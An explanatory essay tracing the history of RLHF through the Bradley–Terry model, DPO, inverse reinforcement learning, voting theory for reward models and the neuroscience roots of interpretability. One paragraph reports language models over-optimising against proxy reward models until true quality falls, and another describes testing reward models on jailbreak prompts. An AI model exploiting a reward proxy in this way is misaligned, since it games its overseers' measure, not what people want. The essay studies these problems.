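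Thurstone's model also gives exactly Luce's probabilities if the impressions follow a double-exponential distribution instead of a normal one, as *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) explains. In practice the two versions usually fit data about equally well. So a shared formula is weak evidence here that one paper drew on another.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive strength p and states that

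P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

It is usually more convenient to write each strength as the exponential of a score r, which can be any number. The formula then becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives the standard training loss from this principle. For each comparison, the loss is

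−ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

and training adjusts the reward model to lower the average.

Suppose that people preferred A to B in three of four comparisons, and let d be A's score minus B's. The average loss is −[3 ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)] / 4. It is lowest when σ(d) = 3/4, so d = ln 3, or about 1.1. The loss at that gap is 0.56, compared with 0.69 if the scores were equal and 0.80 if the gap were 3. The loss is higher at 3 because that gap assigns too low a probability to the one comparison that B won. On the Elo scale that chess players use today, a gap of ln 3 is about 190 points.

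Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, because only differences enter the formula. Developers therefore have to fix the zero point by convention. For example, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) shifts the scores so that answers written by people average zero. If people had chosen A all four times, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, which developers have to prevent by stopping training early or penalising large scores.

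### Utility and the art of asking

The idea that one should maximise the scores comes from utility theory, not from the Bradley–Terry model. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the theory back to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised weighing both how good or bad an outcome is and how probable it is. Frank Ramsey made this quantitative in an essay published in 1931. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey a few consistency rules acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

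Bradley–Terry scores measure how reliably people choose one option over another, not how much more utility it gives them, yet RLHF treats the scores as if they were utilities. Almost everyone would choose $101 over $100, so the Bradley–Terry gap between them is very large, even though the extra dollar adds little utility. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) makes a related criticism of language-model training, that the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of a preference but not its extent.

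Utility theory also produced a practical discipline, preference elicitation. From the 1970s, decision analysts such as Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked out how to interview people about trade-offs, for example between the cost and safety of an airport. AI researchers later automated the interviews. Their programs estimated how much the answer to each possible question would improve the final decision, a quantity called the expected value of information, and chose the question with the highest estimate.

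### Reinforcement learning from comparisons

People had trained reinforcement-learning agents with human feedback before anyone used comparisons. In TAMER, a 2009 system, a person watched an agent and scored its actions as it went along. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) says that two groups, one led by Riad Akrour and one by Weiwei Cheng, independently introduced learning from preferences in 2011. Eyke Hüllermeier, who co-wrote the survey, belonged to Cheng's group and had long worked on the statistics of rankings. He probably brought the older ideas into reinforcement learning.

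*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is the paper most people now cite as the origin of RLHF. It describes a loop of three processes that run at the same time. An agent acts in a simulated world or a video game, and a person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A neural network learns to assign rewards that predict those choices, and the agent trains to maximise those rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the predicted chance that a person prefers one clip to the other, with each clip's score equal to the sum of the predicted rewards within it.

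With 700 human comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which would be hard to specify in a hand-written reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and in one game the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level.

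Christiano and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry, Luce, the psychologist Roger Shepard and Arpad Elo for the formula. They say that their basic approach is the same as in two papers by Akrour's group, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. They describe their own contribution as making the approach work with deep neural networks and complex tasks. They don't cite Thurstone or Zermelo, which is normal when a model has been named after later researchers.

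"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" acknowledges the large literature on preference elicitation but makes less use of it. The paper says that questions should ideally be chosen by the expected value of information. Instead, the team trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, a method the paper calls a crude approximation. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing questions at random. The team already knew of a potentially better method and left it for later, so a literature search wouldn't have helped them.

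Another adjustment does look like a small reinvention. The plain formula implies that people almost never choose the worse option when the gap is large, but people sometimes press the wrong button. The team therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. In the example above, this raises the estimated gap from ln 3 to ln 3.5, or about 1.25, because some of the votes for B were presumably accidents. Psychologists who study perception call this a lapse rate, and had shown by 2001 that ignoring it distorts estimates. The 2017 paper presents the adjustment as a fix found in early experiments, and none of its references covers the psychologists' work.

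### Language models

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model. Paid labellers saw four continuations of a text and picked the best. The reward model's loss used the formula e^(r_b) / Σ e^(r_i) for the probability of picking continuation b, which is exactly Luce's 1959 choice rule. Ziegler and colleagues credit Christiano and colleagues when describing the method, but do not mention Luce or Bradley and Terry there.

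To stop the language model from drifting into strange text that happened to score well, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. The penalty is large when the model in training gives an answer a much higher probability than the original model did, and β sets the penalty's weight. They credit the penalty to earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues.

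The labels were noisy. When choosing among four options, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and they agreed with the paid labellers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. The summarising models learned to copy whole sentences, possibly because labellers took copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) switched to pairwise comparisons and trained its labellers much more closely. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other. People preferred the summaries of a model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. The paper credits its reward model to "learning to rank", a branch of machine learning that grew out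 of web search. In 2005 Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft had used the same loss to train a neural network called RankNet on pairs of search results. By 2020 the formula had reached language models by two routes, and the paper's description of the loss no longer gave its statistical name.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT, which applied the recipe to general instructions. Later that year, OpenAI said that it had trained ChatGPT by nearly the same method.

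A typical answer in a reward model's training data appears in only one comparison, whereas chess ratings draw on many games per player. Chatbot rankings also have plenty of data. By 2024, one public website where users compare chatbots had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that one comparison per answer is far too few to estimate a separate score for each. Reward models still work because the network predicts scores from features of the text, so what it learns from one answer helps it score others. In 1973 the statistician A. Springall published a version of the Bradley–Terry model that predicts each item's score from its measured characteristics. A modern reward model is essentially Springall's regression with a neural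 network in place of the linear formula, although Christiano and colleagues don't cite him.

### Removing the reward model

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is complicated. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) found a way to train the language model on the comparisons directly. The method, DPO for short, follows from a known property of the penalised reward above. The policy that maximises it is

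π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Suppose that the original model is equally likely to write answers A and B, and that A's reward is higher by ln 3. If β is 1, the best policy writes A three times as often as B, which matches how often people chose it. If β is 0.1, it writes A 3¹⁰ times as often, or about 59,000 times. A fairly mild human preference can thus become a near certainty.

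The constant Z(x) is impossible to compute in practice, because it sums over every answer the model could write. But one can rearrange the equation to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. Substituting what remains into the usual loss gives

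−ln σ( β ln [π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β ln [π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] ),

where y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. This contains only probabilities that the two language models can calculate. Training raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, and the language model's own probabilities serve as the reward model.

The trick works because the formula Christiano and colleagues used depends only on the difference between scores, not on their level, so the constant cancels. The DPO paper names Bradley and Terry, and uses the Plackett–Luce model, a generalisation of theirs, to extend the method to rankings of several answers. Researchers therefore credited the older work again once they needed the formula's mathematical properties as well as its loss.

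*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the equivalence between the two methods rests on an implicit assumption and can fail. Separately, the derivation compares the methods at their optimum, which real training rarely reaches. RLHF also keeps generating and scoring new answers, while DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set. And because most pairs in the data have only one vote, the best-fitting gap for each is infinite, as it was when A won all four comparisons. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed in 2023 that DPO can then push the probability of the rejected answer towards zero however large β is.

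### Inferring rewards from behaviour

One can infer what people are trying to achieve by watching what they do, without asking what they prefer. Control engineers were the first to treat this as a mathematical problem. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked when a given controller, such as an autopilot, is optimal for some cost function. For linear systems with quadratic costs, he found a condition that every optimal controller must meet. Some controllers that keep a system stable don't meet it, so not all sensible behaviour is optimal for a cost of this kind.

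Economists developed a statistical version called structural estimation. In a 1987 paper, John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher decided when to replace the engines of city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust assumed that Zurcher weighed the cost of a new engine against the rising cost of running an old one. From ten years of records, Rust estimated which costs would make Zurcher's decisions the best ones, allowing for some randomness. The random part followed the same double-exponential curve that leads to Luce's choice rule, so the formula in Rust's model is closely related to the one in RLHF.

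Stuart Russell gave the problem its AI name, inverse reinforcement learning, in 1998 and pointed to structural estimation as earlier work on it, so the idea was at least partly repurposed. Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms in 2000. The later link to RLHF is also explicit, since Christiano and colleagues cite Ng and Russell and describe their own method as a special case of the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning framework. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes both approaches as trying to recover a hidden human reward function, inverse reinforcement learning from behaviour and RLHF from preferences.

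Inverse reinforcement learning has nevertheless had little influence on the training of language models. Kaufmann and colleagues give four reasons:

- Behaviour usually fits many different rewards. In the extreme case, a person who cares about nothing could behave in any way at all, so a reward of zero fits every record.
- It needs good demonstrations. People can recognise a good backflip by a one-legged robot, but they can't perform one.
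- The trained system struggles to do better than the person it learned from.
- People often don't act in the way they would want a machine to act. A fast driver may still want a cautious self-driving car.

Economists had met the first of these difficulties by the 1990s and dealt with it by adding assumptions, such as a fixed rate at which people discount the future. Such assumptions are easier to make about decisions to replace bus engines than about conversation, where nobody knows what the relevant costs would be.

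Language models can also learn from demonstrations more simply, because pre-training and fine-tuning on sample answers already imitate human text without inferring the writers' goals. Comparisons then add information that imitation lacks about which outputs are better than the average human example. Lambert and colleagues think that the neglect of inverse reinforcement learning reflects the engineering path by which RLHF happened to become stable, and they want researchers to compare the two methods properly. Both explanations are plausible, since the lack of identification is a real obstacle, but nobody has spent nearly as much effort on scaling up inverse reinforcement learning as on RLHF.

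### Costs, rewards and preferences

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick argue that RLHF merges the ideas of cost, reward and preference, which arose separately. In control theory, a cost is a quantity an engineer specifies, such as the energy a motor uses, and it has a definite minimum. The idea of reward comes from the study of animal learning. Food rewards a hungry rat because of how rats evolved, and in reinforcement learning the environment likewise returns the same reward whenever the agent takes the same action in the same situation. In economics, a preference is a person's ranking of options, which can change and can depend on what the person knows.

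Reinforcement learning can be used to maximise any numerical reward, whatever it represents. One account holds that this is how assumptions that were reasonable for motors and mazes ended up in conversational systems. These include the assumptions that people's goals can all be measured, that a higher score means better behaviour, and that an optimal solution exists. RLHF adds others, for instance that pairwise choices are an adequate basis for human values, and that a single model can represent many people, which is a question for voting theory.

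They offer a history and a list of questions, and don't test any of this experimentally. They also partly accept a reply that a developer could make, that a reward model only has to be a useful proxy. They prefer the name "reward model" to "preference model" because it doesn't claim to represent what people value. But a proxy is subject to Goodhart's law, and in 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect. They optimised language models against reward models of various sizes, and used a larger model to stand in for the true judge. The reward model's score kept rising while the judge's score peaked and then fell. The penalty in RLHF is a partial remedy, needed because the reward is only reliable near the data that produced it.

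Sun and colleagues write that the founding papers on RLHF never said what has to be true of human labellers for the Bradley–Terry model to apply. They supply one set of assumptions, in which each answer has a fixed true value, each labeller adds a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a logistic curve. On this reading, a 75% preference for answer A means that three-quarters of people firmly prefer A. On Thurstone's reading, it could mean that each person wavers and picks A three times in four. The loss function doesn't distinguish these cases, but they call for different behaviour from the language model. People who waver might be content with either answer, whereas if preferences are firm, a quarter of people will reliably dislike A.

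Sun and colleagues also argue that the Bradley–Terry model isn't necessary. To pick the best of several answers, a reward model only has to put them in the right order, and an ordinary classifier can do that. They support this with more than 12,000 training runs. Their argument holds for choosing among finished answers, but it is less convincing for RLHF with a penalty, where the size of the gap between rewards also matters, as the example with β showed.

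### Assumptions that had already failed

By the time of the 2017 paper, psychologists and economists had spent decades testing three properties that the Bradley–Terry model takes for granted.

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that this was an artefact of careless experiments, but they found the same pattern. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, so their answer depends partly on the question.

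RLHF developers mostly respond by controlling how the question is asked. They use comparisons instead of scores, because Christiano and colleagues found that people gave comparisons more consistently. They also write detailed instructions and monitor agreement, as Stiennon and colleagues did. This makes the data more consistent, but the data then partly reflects the instructions. Lambert and colleagues point out that preferences also drift over time, including within a long labelling session. Collecting new labels during training helps keep the data up to date. Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers preferred the summaries of a model trained this way 71% of the time, although the main benefit was probably that the reward model was trained on the new kinds of output the model produced.

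In a 1960 review, the economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom that the relative odds of choosing between two options don't depend on what else is available. Suppose someone is equally likely to choose a recording of Debussy or one of Beethoven, and a shop then adds a second recording of the same Beethoven piece. Luce's formula predicts that the chance of choosing Debussy falls from a half to a third, but it should hardly change, since the two Beethoven recordings compete mainly with each other. Later experiments found that adding a clearly inferior option can even make people more likely to choose the option it resembles.

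Debreu's objection applies directly to the four-way choices of 2019, because one language model often writes two nearly identical continuations, which then split the vote. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem, which is a good reason to use them that Stiennon and colleagues don't give. Other effects of context remain, such as labellers' tendency to prefer longer answers. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the preference for their larger model's summaries over human ones fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Randomising the order of the answers is another easy precaution that survey researchers have long used.

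**Transitivity.** A single scale of scores implies that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In 1969 Amos Tversky built a series of gambles, each with slightly better odds and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Some participants chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, whose odds looked almost the same, but chose the better odds when comparing the first gamble with the last. The evidence for this failure is weaker than for the other two. Tversky had selected participants who showed this tendency in a pilot, and in 2011 Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued that most such data fit transitive preferences with some random variation.

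The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent cycles in preferences. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in three of four comparisons. Every item then has four wins and four losses, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance for each pair, even though people chose one item over the other three times out of four. Nash learning from human feedback, a 2023 method, avoids this by predicting the winner of each pair without a common scale, then training a policy that no alternative beats more than half the time. Most developers still use scores, probably because scores are simpler and true cycles seem uncommon in one person's judgments.

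The 2017 paper also assumed that people judge a clip by the sum of the rewards in it. Psychologists had grounds to doubt this too. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water, and most preferred to repeat the longer of two trials because its last half-minute was slightly less cold. In 2022, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues reported that regret, or how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available, predicted people's choices between clips better than summed reward did. The issue largely does not arise with language models, because developers usually score an answer as a whole.

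Someone who read the older work in 2017 could have predicted many of these problems. They would have found fewer solutions, because psychologists were mostly trying to describe how people choose, and a developer still needs some number to maximise.

### Reward modelling in 2026

Reward models remain a standard tool but are no longer the main focus of attention. Lambert's textbook, in its edition of late November 2026, describes training after pre-training as a combination of imitating sample answers, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last method, a program checks whether the model solved a mathematics problem or wrote working code, so there is no need to model anyone's judgment. Lambert writes that most innovation is now in this area. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1, the model that made the method popular, used only about 5% as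 much computing as pre-training, and the share has since grown at other developers. Preference learning remains the main way to shape style, tone and other qualities that no program can check.

The Bradley–Terry reward model is still the most common type in preference learning. Newer types depart from the 1952 formula to different degrees. An outcome reward model predicts whether an answer is correct, and a process reward model judges each step of the reasoning. Developers also use language models as judges, often with written criteria for the particular prompt. These criteria avoid some of the problems with unstable preferences by replacing a labeller's impression with an explicit standard, but somebody still has to choose them.

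Specialists differ on how far DPO has displaced reinforcement learning. *TLRS-DPO* (November 2026) calls DPO the foundation of modern preference alignment methods. Lambert says that DPO made preference training accessible to groups with small budgets from late 2023, but that methods based on reinforcement learning still prevail where performance matters most. The two views are compatible if the first describes academic research and the second the largest developers. Most of these methods still model comparisons with the formula Zermelo devised for chess.

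## Voting theory and the problem of combining preferences

A reward model trained on many people's choices has to combine them into one set of scores. When people disagree, this amounts to holding a vote, which mathematicians have studied since the eighteenth century. The founding papers on RLHF cited statistical work on preferences but made little use of voting theory. The best-known analysis of RLHF as a voting rule appeared in December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT.

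### Borda, Condorcet and Arrow

In the 1780s two members of the French Academy of Sciences favoured different ways of choosing among several candidates. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed giving candidates points for their place on each ballot. With three candidates, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. The Marquis de Condorcet thought that a candidate who beats every other in a head-to-head vote should win. Ramon Llull had already described elections by head-to-head votes in 1299, and Nicholas of Cusa had described a points system like Borda's in the 1430s.

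Condorcet noticed that there may be no candidate who beats every other in a head-to-head vote. If three groups of equal size rank the candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two-thirds of voters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The majority's preferences are cyclic even though each voter's are consistent.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of trouble is unavoidable. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He required a rule to respect unanimous preferences and to rank any two options based only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet both conditions copy the ranking of one fixed person, a dictator. Social choice theory grew largely out of this result. Researchers in the field usually state desirable properties, called axioms, and work out which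 rules satisfy them.

### How reward learning counts votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is its average win rate on a different scale. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each answer any score. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the actual one. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so answers that win more often get higher scores.

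Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner. But B has an average Borda score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, compared with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for A and 0.4 for C. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although only 40% do. Training can then magnify the gap. With β at 0.1, a language model that initially wrote A and B equally often would end up writing B about 21 times as often as A.

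B is not obviously the wrong choice, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes Borda's rule as favouring broad acceptability, which its supporters call compromise and its critics call blandness.

The influence of C is harder to defend. If people had compared only A and B, A would have won, so including C changes the result even though C has no chance of winning. Both groups rank C directly below B, as they might if C were a clumsier paraphrase of B. Voting theorists call such options clones. Language models produce many paraphrases, and Halpern and colleagues warn that rewards can depend on how many versions of an answer were in the sample. In 2025 Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proposed giving less weight to answers that have close neighbours.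 Their guarantee covers copies so similar that people can hardly tell them apart, and the developer must first choose a measure of similarity.

Voting theorists have long known that Borda's rule also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 0.8 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who want to influence a model have the same incentive.

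The theorem has been found several times. Halpern and colleagues trace its key equation to Zermelo's paper on chess tournaments. Others later rediscovered the equation, including Lester Ford in 1957. In 2009, Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues stated the link with Borda's rule in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan and colleagues credit a 2014 paper on ranking with similar results but cite neither Zermelo nor Anderson. They knowingly applied voting theory to RLHF but probably rediscovered this theorem without knowing its full history.

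### Mixed criteria

Comparisons leave out how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions, and perhaps 80% of its users come from high-income families. Most users prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention them less. The information would have helped the minority much more than it inconvenienced everyone else. A simple majority vote would have the same result as Borda's rule here. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

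The paper's main experiment concerns mixed criteria rather than mixed populations, using an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons record which answer is more helpful and half record which is more harmless. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

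| Training data and method | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard method | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious method | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious method predicts a range of scores for each answer and rates the answer by the bottom of that range. Answers that do well on one criterion and badly on the other have a wide range, so they get low ratings.

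The experiment provides good evidence that mixing criteria causes harm, but little evidence about Borda's rule in particular, because it did not compare that rule with another way of counting the same votes. Meta had also met the problem in practice. It trained Llama 2, released in July 2023, using separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals sometimes conflict. The theory is more useful when nobody recorded which criterion an annotator had in mind, since separate models are then impossible.

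### Axioms for reward models

In early 2024, many researchers connected social choice theory to RLHF. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) lists nine independent papers that did so while it was in progress. This looks like independent invention, prompted by the sudden importance of RLHF. A few writers, including Mahendra Prasad in 2018, had already proposed social choice theory for aligning AI in general, but they did not analyse how reward models are trained.

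*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a position paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, argues that social choice theory can help decide whom to ask for feedback, what form it should take and how to combine it. Conitzer specializes in computational social choice, and his co-authors include Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on RLHF, and Stuart Russell. The paper has no technical results, but it is an example of researchers in social choice and AI alignment working together.

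Ge and colleagues tested reward learning against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to agree with the majority on every pair of answers if it can represent a ranking that does. They proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, Bradley–Terry training and a broad family of similar methods can violate both axioms.

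The first violation is surprising, because every standard voting rule respects unanimity, and so does Bradley–Terry training if each answer gets its own score. The violation arises when the model must score all the answers with the same few weights. An example adapted from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) involves only one person, who gives accuracy a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 0.5. Compared with answer Y, answer X has one more unit of detail, while answer Z has 0.01 units more accuracy and 0.01 units less detail. The person therefore ranks them X, Z, Y. If the total size of the model's weights is fixed, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on detail, because that most confidently predicts the preferences for X over Y and X over Z, where the differences are large. Z then scores below Y, although the only person consulted prefers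 Z. With several people, their disagreements limit the weights in a similar way.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It builds on the rule named after Arthur Copeland, which ranks candidates by how many head-to-head votes they win. Their version fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the answer with the most wins, chosen only from answers that a weighted sum of the features could put there without overruling a unanimous preference. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods.

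Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks, though they haven't extended the proof to the large networks that developers use. For simple linear rewards, they could guarantee unanimity by changing the data so that the differences between compared options are equal in size and spread evenly across all directions. Majority consistency still failed, but they doubt that it is always desirable. If 51% of people want one thing and 49% another, the axiom can require the model to reflect only the 51%'s preference, even though a mixture might be better.

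Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the first axiom matters even though thousands of people rarely all agree, because the voters can also be written principles. Some developers have a model judge answers against a short list of principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the same answer can easily do best on all of them.

The best test on real preferences is by Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. In their data, the five people in each group ranked four statements written by a language model. A linear Bradley–Terry model fitted to 500 such votes reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. A method designed to respect the axioms reversed 0.4% and 1.7%. The failure therefore occurs outside the theorists' constructed examples. But the paper compares the methods on the same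 statements they were fitted to, so the results don't show which would do better on new answers. It also didn't train a language model on either reward.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback, which avoids a common scale of scores, is also an old voting rule. In 1965 the French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed choosing a winner by lottery, with the probabilities set so that no other lottery would beat it on average in a head-to-head vote. Peter Fishburn developed the idea in 1984 under the name "maximal lotteries". In the circular example, each candidate gets a probability of one-third. In the 60–40 example, A is certain to win because it beats both alternatives.

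Nash learning applies the same condition to language models, using policies instead of lotteries. The two are equivalent for a single prompt with a fixed list of possible answers and no penalty for moving away from the original model. If P is the probability that one policy beats another, its margin of victory is 2P − 1, so a policy that maximises the worst-case P also maximises the worst-case margin.

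Halpern and colleagues note that researchers had already rediscovered maximal lotteries independently at least twice, once in voting theory and once in machine learning. Hollender and Kraiczy point to papers from 2023 and 2025 that explicitly connect maximal lotteries with preference-based training. The connection is useful because researchers can now apply theorems about the voting rule to the training method. For example, Paul Gölz and colleagues (2025) studied how far the average benefit to people can fall below the best possible when a method sees only comparisons. They found that with one comparison per person, Nash learning has essentially the best possible worst-case guarantee, while standard reward learning has a weaker one.

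Several groups have tried Nash learning on real language models. The theory often guarantees good results only for an average of all the models produced during training, and storing them all would be impractical. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, developed a version whose guarantee applies to the final model, and it beat their baseline methods in head-to-head comparisons. The experiment measured success by win rate, which Nash learning is designed to maximise, so it mainly shows that the algorithm works as intended.

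Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that Nash learning still averages away disagreement. A policy that usually wins but occasionally gives a catastrophic answer can score the same on average as one that never gives such an answer. They give bad outcomes more weight in the objective, and report better safety results with no significant loss in overall win rate. This addresses a concern that neither Borda's rule nor maximal lotteries was designed for.

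### What developers use, and whether one score is enough

Many developers already use a voting rule other than Borda's, perhaps without realizing it. When several people label the same pair of answers, developers often keep only the majority's choice and discard the split as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry training on these majority labels follows Copeland's rule. In the 60–40 example, A then has two wins, B one and C none, so the reward model ranks A first, whereas Borda's rule ranks B first.

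Deliberate use of voting theory seems to be confined to research. Halpern and colleagues don't name any developer that has adopted maximal lotteries or Ge and colleagues' rule for a deployed model, although researchers at Google DeepMind helped invent Nash learning. The nearest case may be a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. Participants voted on principles rather than on individual answers.

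Theorists haven't agreed on a replacement either. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues write in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) that it remains unclear what should replace standard RLHF. They examine rules under which nobody gains by lying about their preferences, such as following the preferences of one person chosen at random. In the 60–40 example, that rule would choose A 60% of the time and B 40%. The rule is fair in a sense, but many developers would hesitate to give a randomly chosen person complete control.

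Using a single score for each answer can be reasonable. Labellers often follow detailed instructions and judge qualities on which most people agree, so much of their disagreement is noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that Bradley–Terry training does rank answers by average benefit if hidden factors add the same kind of noise to every answer. A single score can also follow majority preferences. In 2025 Jiancong Xiao and colleagues satisfied both of Ge and colleagues' axioms by changing the weights in the Bradley–Terry loss, though they assumed that the model could give each answer any score. A single score is much harder to defend for politics, religion and other subjects on which people disagree because their values differ, since it then involves an unstated choice about whose values should prevail.

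Voting theory became relevant to AI alignment when developers began to train one chatbot for millions of people with differing preferences. It would have been of limited use to the researchers who trained a simulated robot to do backflips in 2017, because hardly anyone disagreed about what a good backflip was. Its predictions about how reward models combine conflicting choices were correct, but nobody has measured how much this affects the users of deployed systems. Researchers could test this directly by training two language models on the same people's comparisons, changing only the voting rule, and asking a new sample of the same population which model serves them better.

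## Interpretability and its descent from neuroscience and computer vision

Three approaches that neuroscientists use to study brains have close counterparts in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks. Neuroscientists look for the stimulus that makes a neuron respond most, describe neural activity as a combination of a few features, and damage or stimulate part of a brain to see what changes. Interpretability researchers knowingly adopted the detailed mathematics of sparse features. For preferred stimuli and lesions, they mostly shared the neuroscientists' way of thinking but got their methods elsewhere.

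An artificial neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and usually passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which corresponds loosely to the firing rate of a brain cell. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which can also be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

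### The search for a preferred stimulus

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while showing the animals light and dark spots from glass slides. One cell hardly responded to the spots but fired rapidly when the edge of a slide cast a faint moving shadow. It responded to lines at a particular angle, and other cells responded to other angles. Physiologists call the stimulus that excites a cell most its preferred stimulus.

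In 1972, the British physiologist Horace Barlow drew a general theory from such findings. He proposed that the activity of a single neuron represents something specific in the outside world, and that the brain encodes a scene with as few active neurons as possible. The first idea justifies studying neurons one at a time, and the second is a precursor of sparse coding.

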